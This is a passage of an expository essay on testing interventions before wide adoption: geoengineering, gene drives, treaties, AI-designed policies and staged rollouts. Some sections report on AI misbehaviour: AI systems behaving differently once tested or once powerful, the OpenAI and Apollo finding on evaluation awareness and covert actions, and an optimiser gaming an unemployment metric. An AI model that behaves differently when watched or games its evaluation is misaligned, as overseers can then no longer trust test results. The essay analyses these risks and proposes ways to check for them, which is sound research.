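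MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that people could learn something from a weaker test. They used a climate model to simulate sunlight that dimmed and brightened in regular cycles of 2 to 64 years, because a regular cycle is easier to distinguish from natural variation than a steady change is. They calculated that a ten-year test, about a tenth as strong as a doubling of carbon dioxide, could show with 90% confidence that the climate's response was at most 1.5°C larger than estimated. This is a loose limit, since the model warmed by only about 2.2°C when carbon dioxide doubled. Estimating the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with a stronger test.

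A short test would also give a misleading picture of rainfall. Land cools faster than the ocean, and the temperature difference between them affects the monsoon. For each degree of global cooling, Indian rainfall in the model changed about six times as much with a two-year cycle as with a 64-year one. Short tests and eruptions therefore make long-term injection look worse for the monsoon than it probably would be. They also cannot reveal slow effects, such as changes in ocean currents.

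The two groups disagree less than it seems. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that their test could accurately be called "sub-scale deployment". It would still affect the whole world, but at a lower dose.

Far smaller experiments can answer questions about the particles. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) describes a programme that the non-profit Reflective modelled on clinical trials. Climate models disagree by about a factor of two on how much each tonne of sulphur would cool the planet, and about 40% of the disagreement comes from how particles form and grow. The first outdoor phase would release roughly 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, too little to affect the surface climate, and track the particles. Gruener estimates that this could reduce the uncertainty about cooling by about 25%. A second phase would use a larger release to study how winds spread the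 particles around the globe, and could bring the total reduction to about two thirds. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* puts the cost of the second phase at between $270 million and $1.14 billion.

These are the organisation's own estimates. Releasing ten tonnes into clean air also may not show how particles grow inside a permanent cloud, which was part of Robock's objection. The third phase would be a slow, monitored cooling of the planet, and no smaller trial can replace it. But it would be fairly easy to stop early on, because if injections had cooled the world by 0.1°C, stopping them would bring back only about 0.1°C of warming.

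Few outdoor geoengineering experiments have taken place. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* lists two completed aerosol releases since 2008, in Russia and the UK, and mentions university projects in the UK and Sweden that organisers cancelled after opposition. According to POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, the UK is funding five small outdoor experiments, but the government has no plans to use solar radiation modification.

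### Genes that spread by themselves

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A *gene drive* copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to reduce the number of malaria-carrying mosquitoes or stop them from transmitting the disease. Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*.

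Suppose a drive copies itself perfectly, does its carriers no harm and starts with a 0.1% share of the gene copies in a well-mixed population. Only animals that inherit the ordinary gene from both parents can pass it on, so its share is squared in each generation. After 12 generations it is

0.999^(2¹²) = 0.999^4096 ≈ 1.7%.

In an idealized case, a gene drive rises from 0.1% to about 98%. Real drives are less efficient, but a successful one could still spread far beyond its release site and eventually reach the villages researchers had chosen as controls.

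*Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) adapts the WHO's staged testing plan to these mosquitoes. The plan moves from the laboratory to small, confined field trials, then to larger open trials, and finally to general use with continued monitoring. James and colleagues treat the end of laboratory testing as a major decision point because even a small release might establish the drive in the wild permanently.

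Scientists who want field trials disagree about whether a trial of a self-spreading gene drive can be confined. Lanzaro and Kormos (2025), in *Is Gene Drive Research Losing Traction?*, complain that guideline writers treat small trials like continent-wide releases. They suggest starting on islands or in isolated mainland habitats. Esvelt (2025), in *Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation*, answers that releasing a self-spreading drive "isn't a trial – it's deployment". He argues that one pregnant mosquito in a vehicle could carry the drive past any barrier, and that somebody might move the insects on purpose, as people once smuggled a rabbit virus from Australia to New Zealand. He adds that researchers could not feasibly consult the millions of Africans it might affect.

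Esvelt would first test drives that die out. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (2017) explains one such design, the *daisy drive*, in which element D helps C to spread, C helps B, and B helps A, which carries the useful change. Nothing helps D, so it becomes rare as its carriers breed with wild animals. With less help from D, C becomes rare too, and so on down the chain until the drive stops.

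In their *Response to “Field Trials Need Genetic Localization, Not Geographic Isolation”* (2025), Lanzaro and Kormos say that testing a local drive "would not be instructive", because Africa needs a drive that spreads without repeated, expensive releases. They want to test that drive on ocean islands whose mosquitoes do not interbreed with mainland ones. They also point out that a saboteur could just as easily carry off mosquitoes with a local drive, though a local drive would probably die out wherever it was taken. Testing a local drive could show whether the genetic change reduces malaria and what else it does to the environment, but not how the self-spreading version would travel, which Lanzaro and Kormos most need to test.

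Gene drives designed to stay local may sometimes spread. Some have a *threshold*, a share of the population below which they die out and above which they spread. In *Confinement Considerations for CRISPR Toxin‐Antidote Gene Drive Systems*, Xu, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated three designs with thresholds of 4.6%, 18% and 61%. The first two could usually invade neighbouring populations, although a narrow corridor or a sharp rise in population density sometimes stopped them. The third retreated even from the area where the researchers had released it. Thresholds were lower for animals that have few young and care for them, so a design that stays local in one species might spread in another.

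According to Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive* (2026), all gene drive research is still in the laboratory, and the project hopes to start field trials in Africa by 2030. In preparation, it released about 16,000 modified male mosquitoes without a gene drive in a village in Burkina Faso on 11 August 2025, as Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*. Target Malaria says that two national agencies and an ethics committee had approved the release, and that the villages had agreed to it. A week after the release, the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the government announced that it had ended the project. Its reasons included biosafety and scientific sovereignty, so it appears to have been judging the eventual gene drive as well as the mosquitoes already released.

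### Agreements that need everyone

With the care credits, each new member brought a little more benefit, so trials at 5% and 10% coverage could check the designer's formula. But a weapons ban may bring no benefit until the last country joins. Suppose ten countries own a weapon that lets any one of them dominate countries without it. If all ten give it up, each gains 10. If even one keeps it, every country that disarmed loses 20. In trials with one, five or nine countries, each country that disarmed would lose 20, and the results would give no evidence that a complete ban is good for everybody.

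Governments can still test whether they would catch a country that cheated. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not. But its monitoring stations are already running and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. In 1988, before an earlier treaty limiting the size of tests came into force, American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites to see whether their instruments were accurate enough to enforce the limit.

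Controls that work for one kind of weapon may not work for another. A biological weapons laboratory, for example, is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

### Failures too rare for a trial to show

Suppose that a community under the town's scheme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any year, perhaps because its common fund runs out. If 50 towns try the scheme for five years, researchers observe 250 community-years. If the towns fail independently, the chance of seeing no collapse is

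0.999^250 ≈ 78%.

The trial will probably end with a perfect record. But if 10,000 communities then adopt the scheme, about ten will collapse every year.

When a series of trials has no failures, statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

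| Trial with no collapses | Community-years | Upper limit on yearly risk | Collapses a year this allows among 10,000 communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 towns for 5 years | 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 50 towns for 20 years | 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 600 towns for 5 years | 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

These figures assume that one community's collapse tells us nothing about the next. If all 10,000 communities run the same software, a single fault could bring them down on the same day. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. For a fault like this, watching 50 towns for five years gives only five years of evidence. Five years without a failure would be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 45%. (The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

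If 10,000 communities shared one design, collapses could still average ten a year, but all 10,000 would collapse together about once every thousand years, leaving no working community to send help. Using several designs would reduce this danger, unless one AI system wrote them all and made the same mistake in each.

### When nobody can learn from the first failure

If ten communities out of 10,000 collapse in a year, the others can help them and change the rules. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot deal with such risks because there is no chance to learn from the error. People's habits for handling danger come from disasters that left survivors. Bostrom's examples include a repressive world regime, so his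 argument also applies to a bad social arrangement that everyone adopts and nobody can undo.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply a similar argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals line by line, so they cannot read a system's goals from its code. They can test a system while it is too weak to overpower humanity, but it may behave differently once it is strong enough and has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superhuman system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving no second attempt. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

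Other researchers expect AI to improve in steps small enough for people to correct mistakes along the way. In 2022, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered an earlier version of the argument. He agreed that people must succeed the first time a failure would be catastrophic, but he argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. If a weaker system deceives its users, for example, researchers can study why and try remedies while the damage is limited.

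Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that, however small the steps, one of them will produce the first system able to defeat humanity. That is correct, but it does not establish how much that system will differ from the one before it. The dispute is therefore about external validity, meaning whether findings from weaker systems hold for stronger ones, and a good safety record cannot settle it. If ten generations of systems had been safe and the eleventh were just like them, its chance of failure could still be as high as 26%. If the eleventh differed in some important way, the record would set no upper limit on that chance. Researchers would learn more from understanding why the first ten were safe than from observing a few more safe generations.

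### What can stand in for a trial

When a full trial is impossible or too dangerous, people can test parts of a change. Examples include tests using ten tonnes of sulphur, mosquitoes without a gene drive, or a network of monitoring stations. Such tests are good for finding a part that doesn't work, but much worse for showing what happens when all the parts operate together, as competition and the pollution tax do in the factory example.

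Models can combine the parts, but researchers have to check them against events they were not built to fit. Pinatubo provided an unusually good check. Within months of the eruption, James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA forecast that the planet would cool by about half a degree by late 1992, and it did. This is strong evidence that their model could predict the effects of one burst of particles, but weaker evidence that it could do so for decades of injection, because Pinatubo's particles fell out of the air before the oceans could respond fully.

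History also offers comparisons for social changes. The town's panel wants to know what would happen to nursing if every town cut working hours at the same time. France reduced its standard working week from 39 hours to 35 from 2000, and its public hospitals, which followed in 2002, struggled to make up the lost hours. A trial in one French town could have missed this, because its hospital could have hired nurses from elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect, since the town's limit is 25 hours and France had no common fund, but it provides evidence from a whole country.

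A reversible version limits the harm if the other evidence turns out to be wrong. Testing the reversal is important too. Esvelt writes that the only well-demonstrated way to recall a self-spreading gene drive is to release a second drive that overwrites the first. He thinks this would at best protect the environment, and would not restore the public's trust.

Making a change reversible can also alter what people learn from it. A country that can leave an arms treaty at six months' notice has good reason to keep its weapons factories in working order, so its behaviour may be poor evidence of how it would act under a permanent ban.

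The invented town could keep its old payroll system ready in case the new software fails. This would cost money every year, and after five years without a failure a council member would probably propose scrapping the old system, although five safe years would be very weak evidence that the town no longer needed a backup.

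## Trials of arrangements designed by AI

AI systems have already designed taxes and rules for sharing money, and written statements that divided groups could accept. Researchers mostly tested these designs on simulated agents or online volunteers. The tests are far smaller than the trial the invented town is considering, but they give some idea of how an AI designer works and where it can go wrong.

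### Taxes learned in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy and trained an AI planner to set its income tax. The agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, and some earn more from building than others. Each run lasts ten tax years. The planner sets a rate for every income bracket at the start of each year, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the agents.

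The agents and the planner all use *reinforcement learning*, in which they try many actions and increasingly choose those that score well. An agent's score rises with its income after tax and falls with the work it does. Zheng and colleagues scored the planner either by the agents' average welfare, with extra weight on those with low incomes, or by equality multiplied by productivity.

In a very simple economy, where each agent only decides how much to work, the planner arrived at almost the same taxes as economist Emmanuel Saez's well-known formula for optimal taxes. In the trading economy with four agents, it did over 8% better than the formula on welfare and over 12% better on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

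The planner set high tax rates on middle incomes and low rates on either side, and the agents learned to exploit this by alternating between low and high incomes. For example, the tax might be 10% on the first 40 coins of yearly income, 60% on the next 120 and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 a year, or 152 in total. If it earns 40 in one year and 280 in the next, it pays 4 and then 88, or 92 in total, on the same income. The planner still beat the formula, but real taxpayers have accountants and would find other ways to reduce their tax.

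*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's lead depends on how the researchers define welfare and on agents being limited to the actions in the model. They cannot, for example, emigrate or vote the planner out. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready to be used as real policy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also does not endorse using its learned policies.

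One advantage of the simulation over a local trial is that every agent lives under the tax, so coverage is 1 and researchers can watch prices and trade adjust to full adoption. A trial in one town involves real people, but its coverage is close to 0.

### A sharing rule trained to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI system design a rule for dividing a common fund among real people playing a game. In each group of four, one player receives 10 coins every round, and the other three receive between 2 and 10 each, depending on the group. Players choose how many of their coins to put into the fund, which grows by 60% and is then divided under the rule.

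Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, and the other three have 2 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each poor player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

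The second rule keeps the rich player interested but leaves the inequality in place. The third rewards the poor players' effort, but the rich player loses half of what he put in and may stop contributing.

Koster and colleagues recorded thousands of people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. An AI system then tried out sharing rules on these virtual players until it found one that won their votes. Another 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the standard rules, and voted on which to use in a last game for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. In the most unequal groups it had no reliable lead over the third rule.

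The AI's rule resembles the third rule, except that it pays hardly anything to players who contribute less than about half their coins. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to share out the fund and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63.3% of new players preferred the AI's rule to the trained players' decisions.

A second AI system did worse because it learned from virtual players that acted only to increase their own earnings. Its rule paid the three poor players and neglected the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone poorer, and 57.2% of people preferred the rule based on imitations of human players. The same mistake could easily happen in the town, because nobody has yet lived under its scheme, whereas Koster and colleagues could learn how people behave from thousands of recorded games.

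The game took under half an hour and paid at most £8, so it is weak evidence of how people would vote after years under such a rule. Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to develop policies that elected people would choose and carry out, and they reject the idea of "AI government".

### Statements of common ground

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that helps groups find a position they can share. Its designers, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, tested it with 5,734 participants, most of whom preferred its statements to those of human mediators (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the majority at a little over 56%. The results held up in an online citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

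*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine holds a simulated election. Each person writes a short opinion, for example on lowering the voting age. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The machine combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner, shows it to the group, and revises it after people criticise it. The first statements gave majority and minority views proportionate weight, but the revised ones gave minority views too much.

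The philosophical objection is that agreement may be the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that a machine built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. A practical difficulty is that groups ended their discussions with the machine less divided than they began. If the town used it to discuss its scheme shortly before the final survey, the panel could not tell whether residents agreed because of the scheme or because of the machine.

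*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because people have limited time to read, write and return as a discussion develops. This would let far more people take part in some sense, but Mill would have objected that the representatives, rather than the people, get all the practice in judging.

None of these projects put a community under rules that its system had designed. An ordinance written by ChatGPT, which the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed unanimously in 2023, comes closer. It deals with who pays to replace a stolen water meter. The Associated Press reported that Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, didn't tell his colleagues where the text had come from until they had passed it. But Rosário had chosen the aim himself, so ChatGPT did more drafting than designing. The ordinance also covered the whole city from the start, so it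 wasn't a trial.

### Simulated people in place of residents

The town's panel could first try the scheme on *language-model agents*. To make one, researchers give a language model a description of a person and ask it to answer or act as that person would.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful study of how well this imitates individuals. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They also filled in surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five published experiments. The researchers then gave a model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version of the paper) either a person's demographic details or their interview and survey answers, and asked it to predict that person's other responses. The participants answered again two weeks later, which showed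 how consistent they were with themselves.

| | Agents given demographics | Agents given interviews and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (two weeks later) |
| Average error in economic games, on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 (two weeks later) |
| Spread of survey answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Typical size of experimental effects | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

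Always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of the survey answers, so demographic details added almost nothing. The interviews and surveys helped a great deal, and agents given both matched people's answers about 92% as often as people matched their own. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives 85% for the earlier agents based on interviews, though the two figures may not cover the same questions.

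The other rows are less encouraging for the town. In the economic games, the part of the study most like paying wages into a common fund, the agents predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice for everybody, and they behaved more like profit-maximisers than the real players did. The agents' answers also varied too little, so a simulated town might contain too few of the very unhappy residents whom the panel most needs to hear about.

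The agents exaggerated the effects of the experiments too, typically by a factor of about five. The panel could not divide every forecast by five, because the exaggeration differed between experiments. In one experiment, the effect on real people was close to zero, but agents given only demographics showed a clear effect in one direction and agents given only surveys showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. Still, the agents were good at telling large effects from small ones across the five experiments (a correlation of 0.92), so they may be more useful for ranking plans than for predicting how much good a plan will do.

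Predicting how groups differ is easier than predicting individuals. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, simulated respondents got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics.

*Exploring Large Language Model Agents for Piloting Social Experiments* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated trial of basic income on AgentSociety, a platform where agents work, shop, travel and talk to one another. Agents given $1,000 a month spent more and were less depressed than the control group. The researchers count this as a match with the OpenResearch trial, but only the directions of two effects matched, and random guesses would get both right a quarter of the time. In the real trial, recipients felt better only during the first year. AgentSociety's designers also acknowledge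 that its economy does not model unemployment or wage bargaining, so the simulation could not show much about whether people would work less.

Piao and colleagues' agents did better on movement during a hurricane. The simulated number of trips in Columbia, South Carolina, differed from the real number by an average of 12.73%. With any past event, a language model's training data may have included the outcome. Piao and colleagues answer that their agents' needs and plans produce each result, and that the hurricane data are not on the open web. This answer is reasonable for the hurricane but weaker for the basic income trial, whose results were in the news.

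Recent critics worry that researchers build their conclusions into the agents. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) traces polarisation in simulated societies to how researchers construct the agents' personas. Piao and colleagues had found that 52% of their agents took more extreme views on gun control after hearing only from agents who agreed with them, compared with 39% after ordinary discussion. If the personas cause such results, a simulated quarrel between neighbours over their allotted hours would be poor evidence about real neighbours. Ye, Cao and colleagues want researchers to stop basing scientific claims on these simulations until they have checked whether the results hold when the set-up changes.

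Piao and colleagues say that simulations cannot completely replace real experiments. Simulated residents are probably most useful to the town for finding faults, such as the trick with the tax brackets.

### Plans that fit the test too well

A human designer may write a plan with the evaluation in mind, but an AI system can check thousands of versions against the evaluation's criteria. The town's panel will judge the scheme partly by unemployment. Official statistics usually count people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the week. Software that divides up the town's paid hours could therefore bring the official unemployment rate close to zero by giving each unemployed resident one hour a week. A system that searches for settings that lower the official rate will find this one, even without any intent to cheat.

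Even when an AI system searches honestly for the best plan, its forecast for the plan it picks is too high. Suppose the system drafts 1,000 plans that would all leave residents exactly as satisfied as before, and its simulation misjudges each plan by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The plan with the highest forecast will show a gain of about 6.5 points, all of it error. With ten plans the false gain would be about 3 points, so considering more plans makes the overestimate larger.

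A real trial corrects this kind of error as long as the designer has not already fitted the plan to the trial. The panel should therefore choose some of the measures after the plan is final. It could publish a list of 60 possible measures, such as sleep, staff turnover and friendships, and draw ten by lot once nobody can change the plan. If the plan does harm on 12 of the 60, the draw has about a 9% chance of missing all 12. The panel would also always report unemployment and income, because the scheme is meant to improve them.

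The lottery costs money because researchers must measure all 60 things before the scheme begins to know what changed. If the panel also draws the towns by lot, researchers would have to take these measurements in every town that might be chosen. Drawing the towns late also means that the plan has to work in any of forty towns, so it will fit each of them less well than a plan written for one. The invented town's scheme was written for that town, so the fairest test of it would be in a second town that the system knew nothing about.

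### Systems that can tell they are in a trial

An AI system can behave differently once the trial starts if it runs the register every month, but not if it only writes the plan. Researchers call a model's recognition that it may be in a test *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model mentioned this possibility in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The true rate of evaluation awareness could be higher, since the measure only counted written mentions. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they showed evaluation awareness.

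These were tests of models in artificial situations, and nobody has shown that a system would run a town better during a trial than afterwards. But a town trial would be easy for the system to recognise. Newspapers would write about it, the contract would give an end date, and the data would all come from one place. To keep the trial secret from the system, the council would have to keep it secret from the residents too.

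Using a *frozen version* of the system, which nobody may retrain or update during the trial, ensures that the country adopts the same software that the town tested. That software can still respond differently to a town and a country. The panel could check for this by giving a separate copy the same records twice, labelled once as the trial and once as the national scheme, and comparing the hours it allots. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the copy might detect that the labels are false.

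It would be safer to have the AI system write a fixed rule and let ordinary software apply it. Koster and colleagues' sharing rule worked this way. It did not take earlier rounds into account, and the researchers could draw the whole rule as a chart of who gets what. Such a rule cannot detect that it is being tested, and residents can check their own hours against it. The town would lose some flexibility, since a fixed rule cannot respond to an epidemic its designer never considered. However, the human referees in that study still lost to the fixed rule, even though they could take earlier rounds into account.

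### Who asks the residents

The town will judge the scheme partly by what residents say about it, and a system that talks to them every week could change what they say. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems out-argued debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. An assistant that explains each month's hours to the nurse and answers her complaints patiently and well might make her more content with hours that are no better for her.

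This could be a benefit, because a good explanation can make a burden easier to bear. To find out how much of the contentment comes from the assistant, the panel could have a randomly chosen 1,000 of the town's 8,000 adults deal instead with a human clerk, who gives them their hours without defending the assignment. At ten minutes per person each month, this would take about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time job. If those residents are much less happy with the same scheme, the assistant accounts for much of the other residents' contentment.

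The final interviews should also be independent of the designer. Human interviewers would need 2,000 hours to talk to 1,000 residents for two hours each, not counting travel or analysis. Park and colleagues' AI interviewer shows that much of this time could be saved, and in their pilot its transcripts were as useful for predicting people's answers as those of trained human interviewers. But the panel would have to make sure that the AI interviewer did not lead people towards an answer, and it should at least come from a different company than the designer. A sensible compromise would be for people to interview a random tenth of the residents and the AI to interview the rest, so that the panel can check whether the two groups give the same answers.

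An independent operator would have to run the scheme too. Otherwise the designer's engineers could improve the results through extra effort, as officials did in China's trials. An outside operator will make more mistakes at first, so a three-year trial may make a good scheme look worse than it would in the long run.

### AI improves faster than a town can test it

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task AI systems can reliably complete doubles about every four months. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, a three-year trial would span nine doublings, and

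2⁹ = 512.

The best systems could handle two-hour tasks when the trial began and would handle tasks of about 1,000 hours, roughly half a working year, by the time it ended. The trend may not last, and it was measured mostly on software tasks, so it doesn't show that the later system would be 512 times better at designing a labour market. But by the end of the trial, the council would very likely be using a system that nobody else would still choose.

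The drawbacks of freezing the system therefore grow as the trial goes on. The company would have to keep an old model running for three years, and residents would have to put up with faults that newer models no longer have. The panel could allow urgent repairs, such as closing a security hole, if an outside body records each change and checks that the old and new versions would allot the same hours. A change that affects people's hours would start a new trial for that part of the scheme.

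If the country then adopts the scheme with the latest system, it will get something the town never tried. This is another reason to prefer a fixed rule, which newer software can apply without changing the scheme that residents tried. The panel can also let later towns start with newer versions while the first town keeps the old one, but fewer towns would then test each version, leaving less evidence about it.

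Much of the delay would remain however quickly AI designed the arrangements. School-leavers need years to train as nurses under the new rules, and public discussion can also take a long time. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys after many rounds of consultation with patients and doctors. The new rules were widely praised, but the process took 20 years. The Habermas Machine can write a statement in seconds, but people still need time to work out whether they agree with it.

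Waiting also does harm if the scheme works. Suppose the country has 10 million workers and the scheme really would cut unemployment from 6% to 3%. Each year of delay would then leave 300,000 people out of work who could have had jobs. This figure comes from the forecast that the town is testing, but supporters will quote it every month of the trial, and it will sound more persuasive each time a newer AI system endorses the plan. Such an endorsement would add little if the newer system had been trained on the same published studies and had no more data on people living under the scheme.

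## Moving from a local trial to wide adoption in stages

A country that tests a plan before adopting it may avoid a lasting mistake, though it loses some years of benefit if the plan is good. If the plan passes, the country can keep learning by extending it gradually instead of everywhere at once.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose the town's panel thinks the scheme has a 70% chance of bringing the country a gain of 100 and a 30% chance of causing a loss of 200, both in billions of dollars. Adopting it everywhere without a trial is worth, on average,

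0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

Now suppose that good plans pass a trial 90% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. If the country adopts the scheme only after a pass, the average value is

0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 200 = 45.

The trial adds 35, although it rejects one good plan in ten. But bad plans might also pass 90% of the time, perhaps because the organisers picked a favourable town and sent in extra staff. The value would then be 63 − 54 = 9. The chance that a plan is good would still be 70% after a pass, so the country would learn nothing from the trial and would reject a tenth of all plans at random.

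Delay reduces these figures. If the gains or losses would be spread evenly over 20 years, a three-year trial leaves 17 of those years, and 45 falls to about 38. If the country expects a newer AI system to replace the scheme after four years, the trial leaves only one year, and 45 falls to about 11. The cost of running the trial could then easily use up the remaining advantage over untested adoption. Long trials therefore make most sense for arrangements that a country intends to keep.

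A pass in the better trial raises the chance that the scheme is good from 70% to 0.63 / 0.72 = 87.5%, so one in eight approved schemes is still bad. The country therefore has reason to keep looking for faults while it expands the scheme.

### How expansion can produce evidence

A country with 20 regions of a million people each could add four regions to the scheme each year, in an order decided by lottery. Researchers call this a *stepped rollout*. The lottery avoids selection bias, because neither ambitious mayors nor friendly ministers decide which regions go first. The staged approach costs little extra if the country could not have trained enough staff to start everywhere at once.

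The results need careful interpretation, because the scheme could have no effect while unemployment falls everywhere for other reasons, say by half a point a year.

| Year | Regions in the scheme | Regions outside | Unemployment in every region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 4.0% |

Averaged over all five years, unemployment is 4.7% in regions under the scheme and 5.5% in regions outside it. The scheme has no effect, but it appears to have cut unemployment by 0.8 points because more regions were in it during the later years, when unemployment was lower. Comparing regions within the same year removes this error, but that is impossible in year five, when every region is in the scheme.

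In that last year, researchers can compare the newest regions only with those that joined earlier. Suppose the scheme raises a household's income by $100 in its first year and by another $100 in each later year. Income then rises by $100 in both the new and the old regions, so the comparison shows no effect.

The rollout also raises national coverage to 80% before the final step, so effects that one town could not produce, such as more expensive nursing, may appear. These effects would be hard to isolate because nursing also becomes more expensive outside the scheme, and national coverage rises only once, alongside other changes. Varying the share of towns that join in each region, as in a saturation design, would show how local effects change with coverage. To measure the effect on national prices, researchers would still need a forecast made in advance or a similar country for comparison.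 The step from 80% to 100% may also differ from earlier steps because hospitals would have nowhere outside the scheme left to hire from.

The country could keep two or three randomly chosen regions outside the scheme for another ten years. This would help reveal slow effects, such as whether fewer school-leavers train as nurses. But residents of those regions would miss the benefits of a good scheme, and their politicians would probably demand to join. Comparison regions can also run out. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, cite Jowell's count of well over 100 British pilots in five years and his worry that there might soon be no "untouched" places left. If AI systems proposed dozens of schemes, a region outside one would often be inside another.

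A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the scheme, whereas normally opponents have to win one to end it. Such clauses sometimes work, as when the American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. But Congress extended President George W. Bush's tax cuts when they were due to expire, and then made most of them permanent. A sunset clause also has the same problem as the short income experiments, because a nurse who expects the scheme to end in five years will plan for that. Once every region has joined, the clause still forces a vote, but voters have no current alternative at home to compare the scheme with.

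The panel should also decide in advance which results will stop the expansion. If it checks the accumulating data every year and uses the usual 5% threshold each time, a scheme with no effect has about a 14% chance of producing a "significant" result at least once in five checks. A threshold of about 1.6% at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%. For signs of harm, the panel may prefer a looser threshold, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a collapse. It might pause the expansion if hospital vacancies in the scheme's regions exceed those outside by 3 percentage points for six months. Setting this rule beforehand makes it harder for supporters to explain the vacancies away, but the comparison becomes impossible once every region has joined.

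### China's route from pilot to national rule

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called China's traditional procedure "experimentation under hierarchy". Local officials try something new, often with the backing of a patron higher up. National leaders pick promising results, have more places test them, and only then make them national policy. Chinese officials call this moving "from point to surface".

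*Institutionalized trial and error* (Liu and Huang, 2025) traces how the procedure became more formal in the country's rural reform zones. The government created the zones in 1987, after the switch from collective to household farming brought a boom and then a sharp fall in grain supplies. Leaders could not agree on what to do next, so the head of their rural research office, Du Runsheng, proposed letting selected places try different policies. In the early years, places won zone status largely through lobbying and inspection tours.

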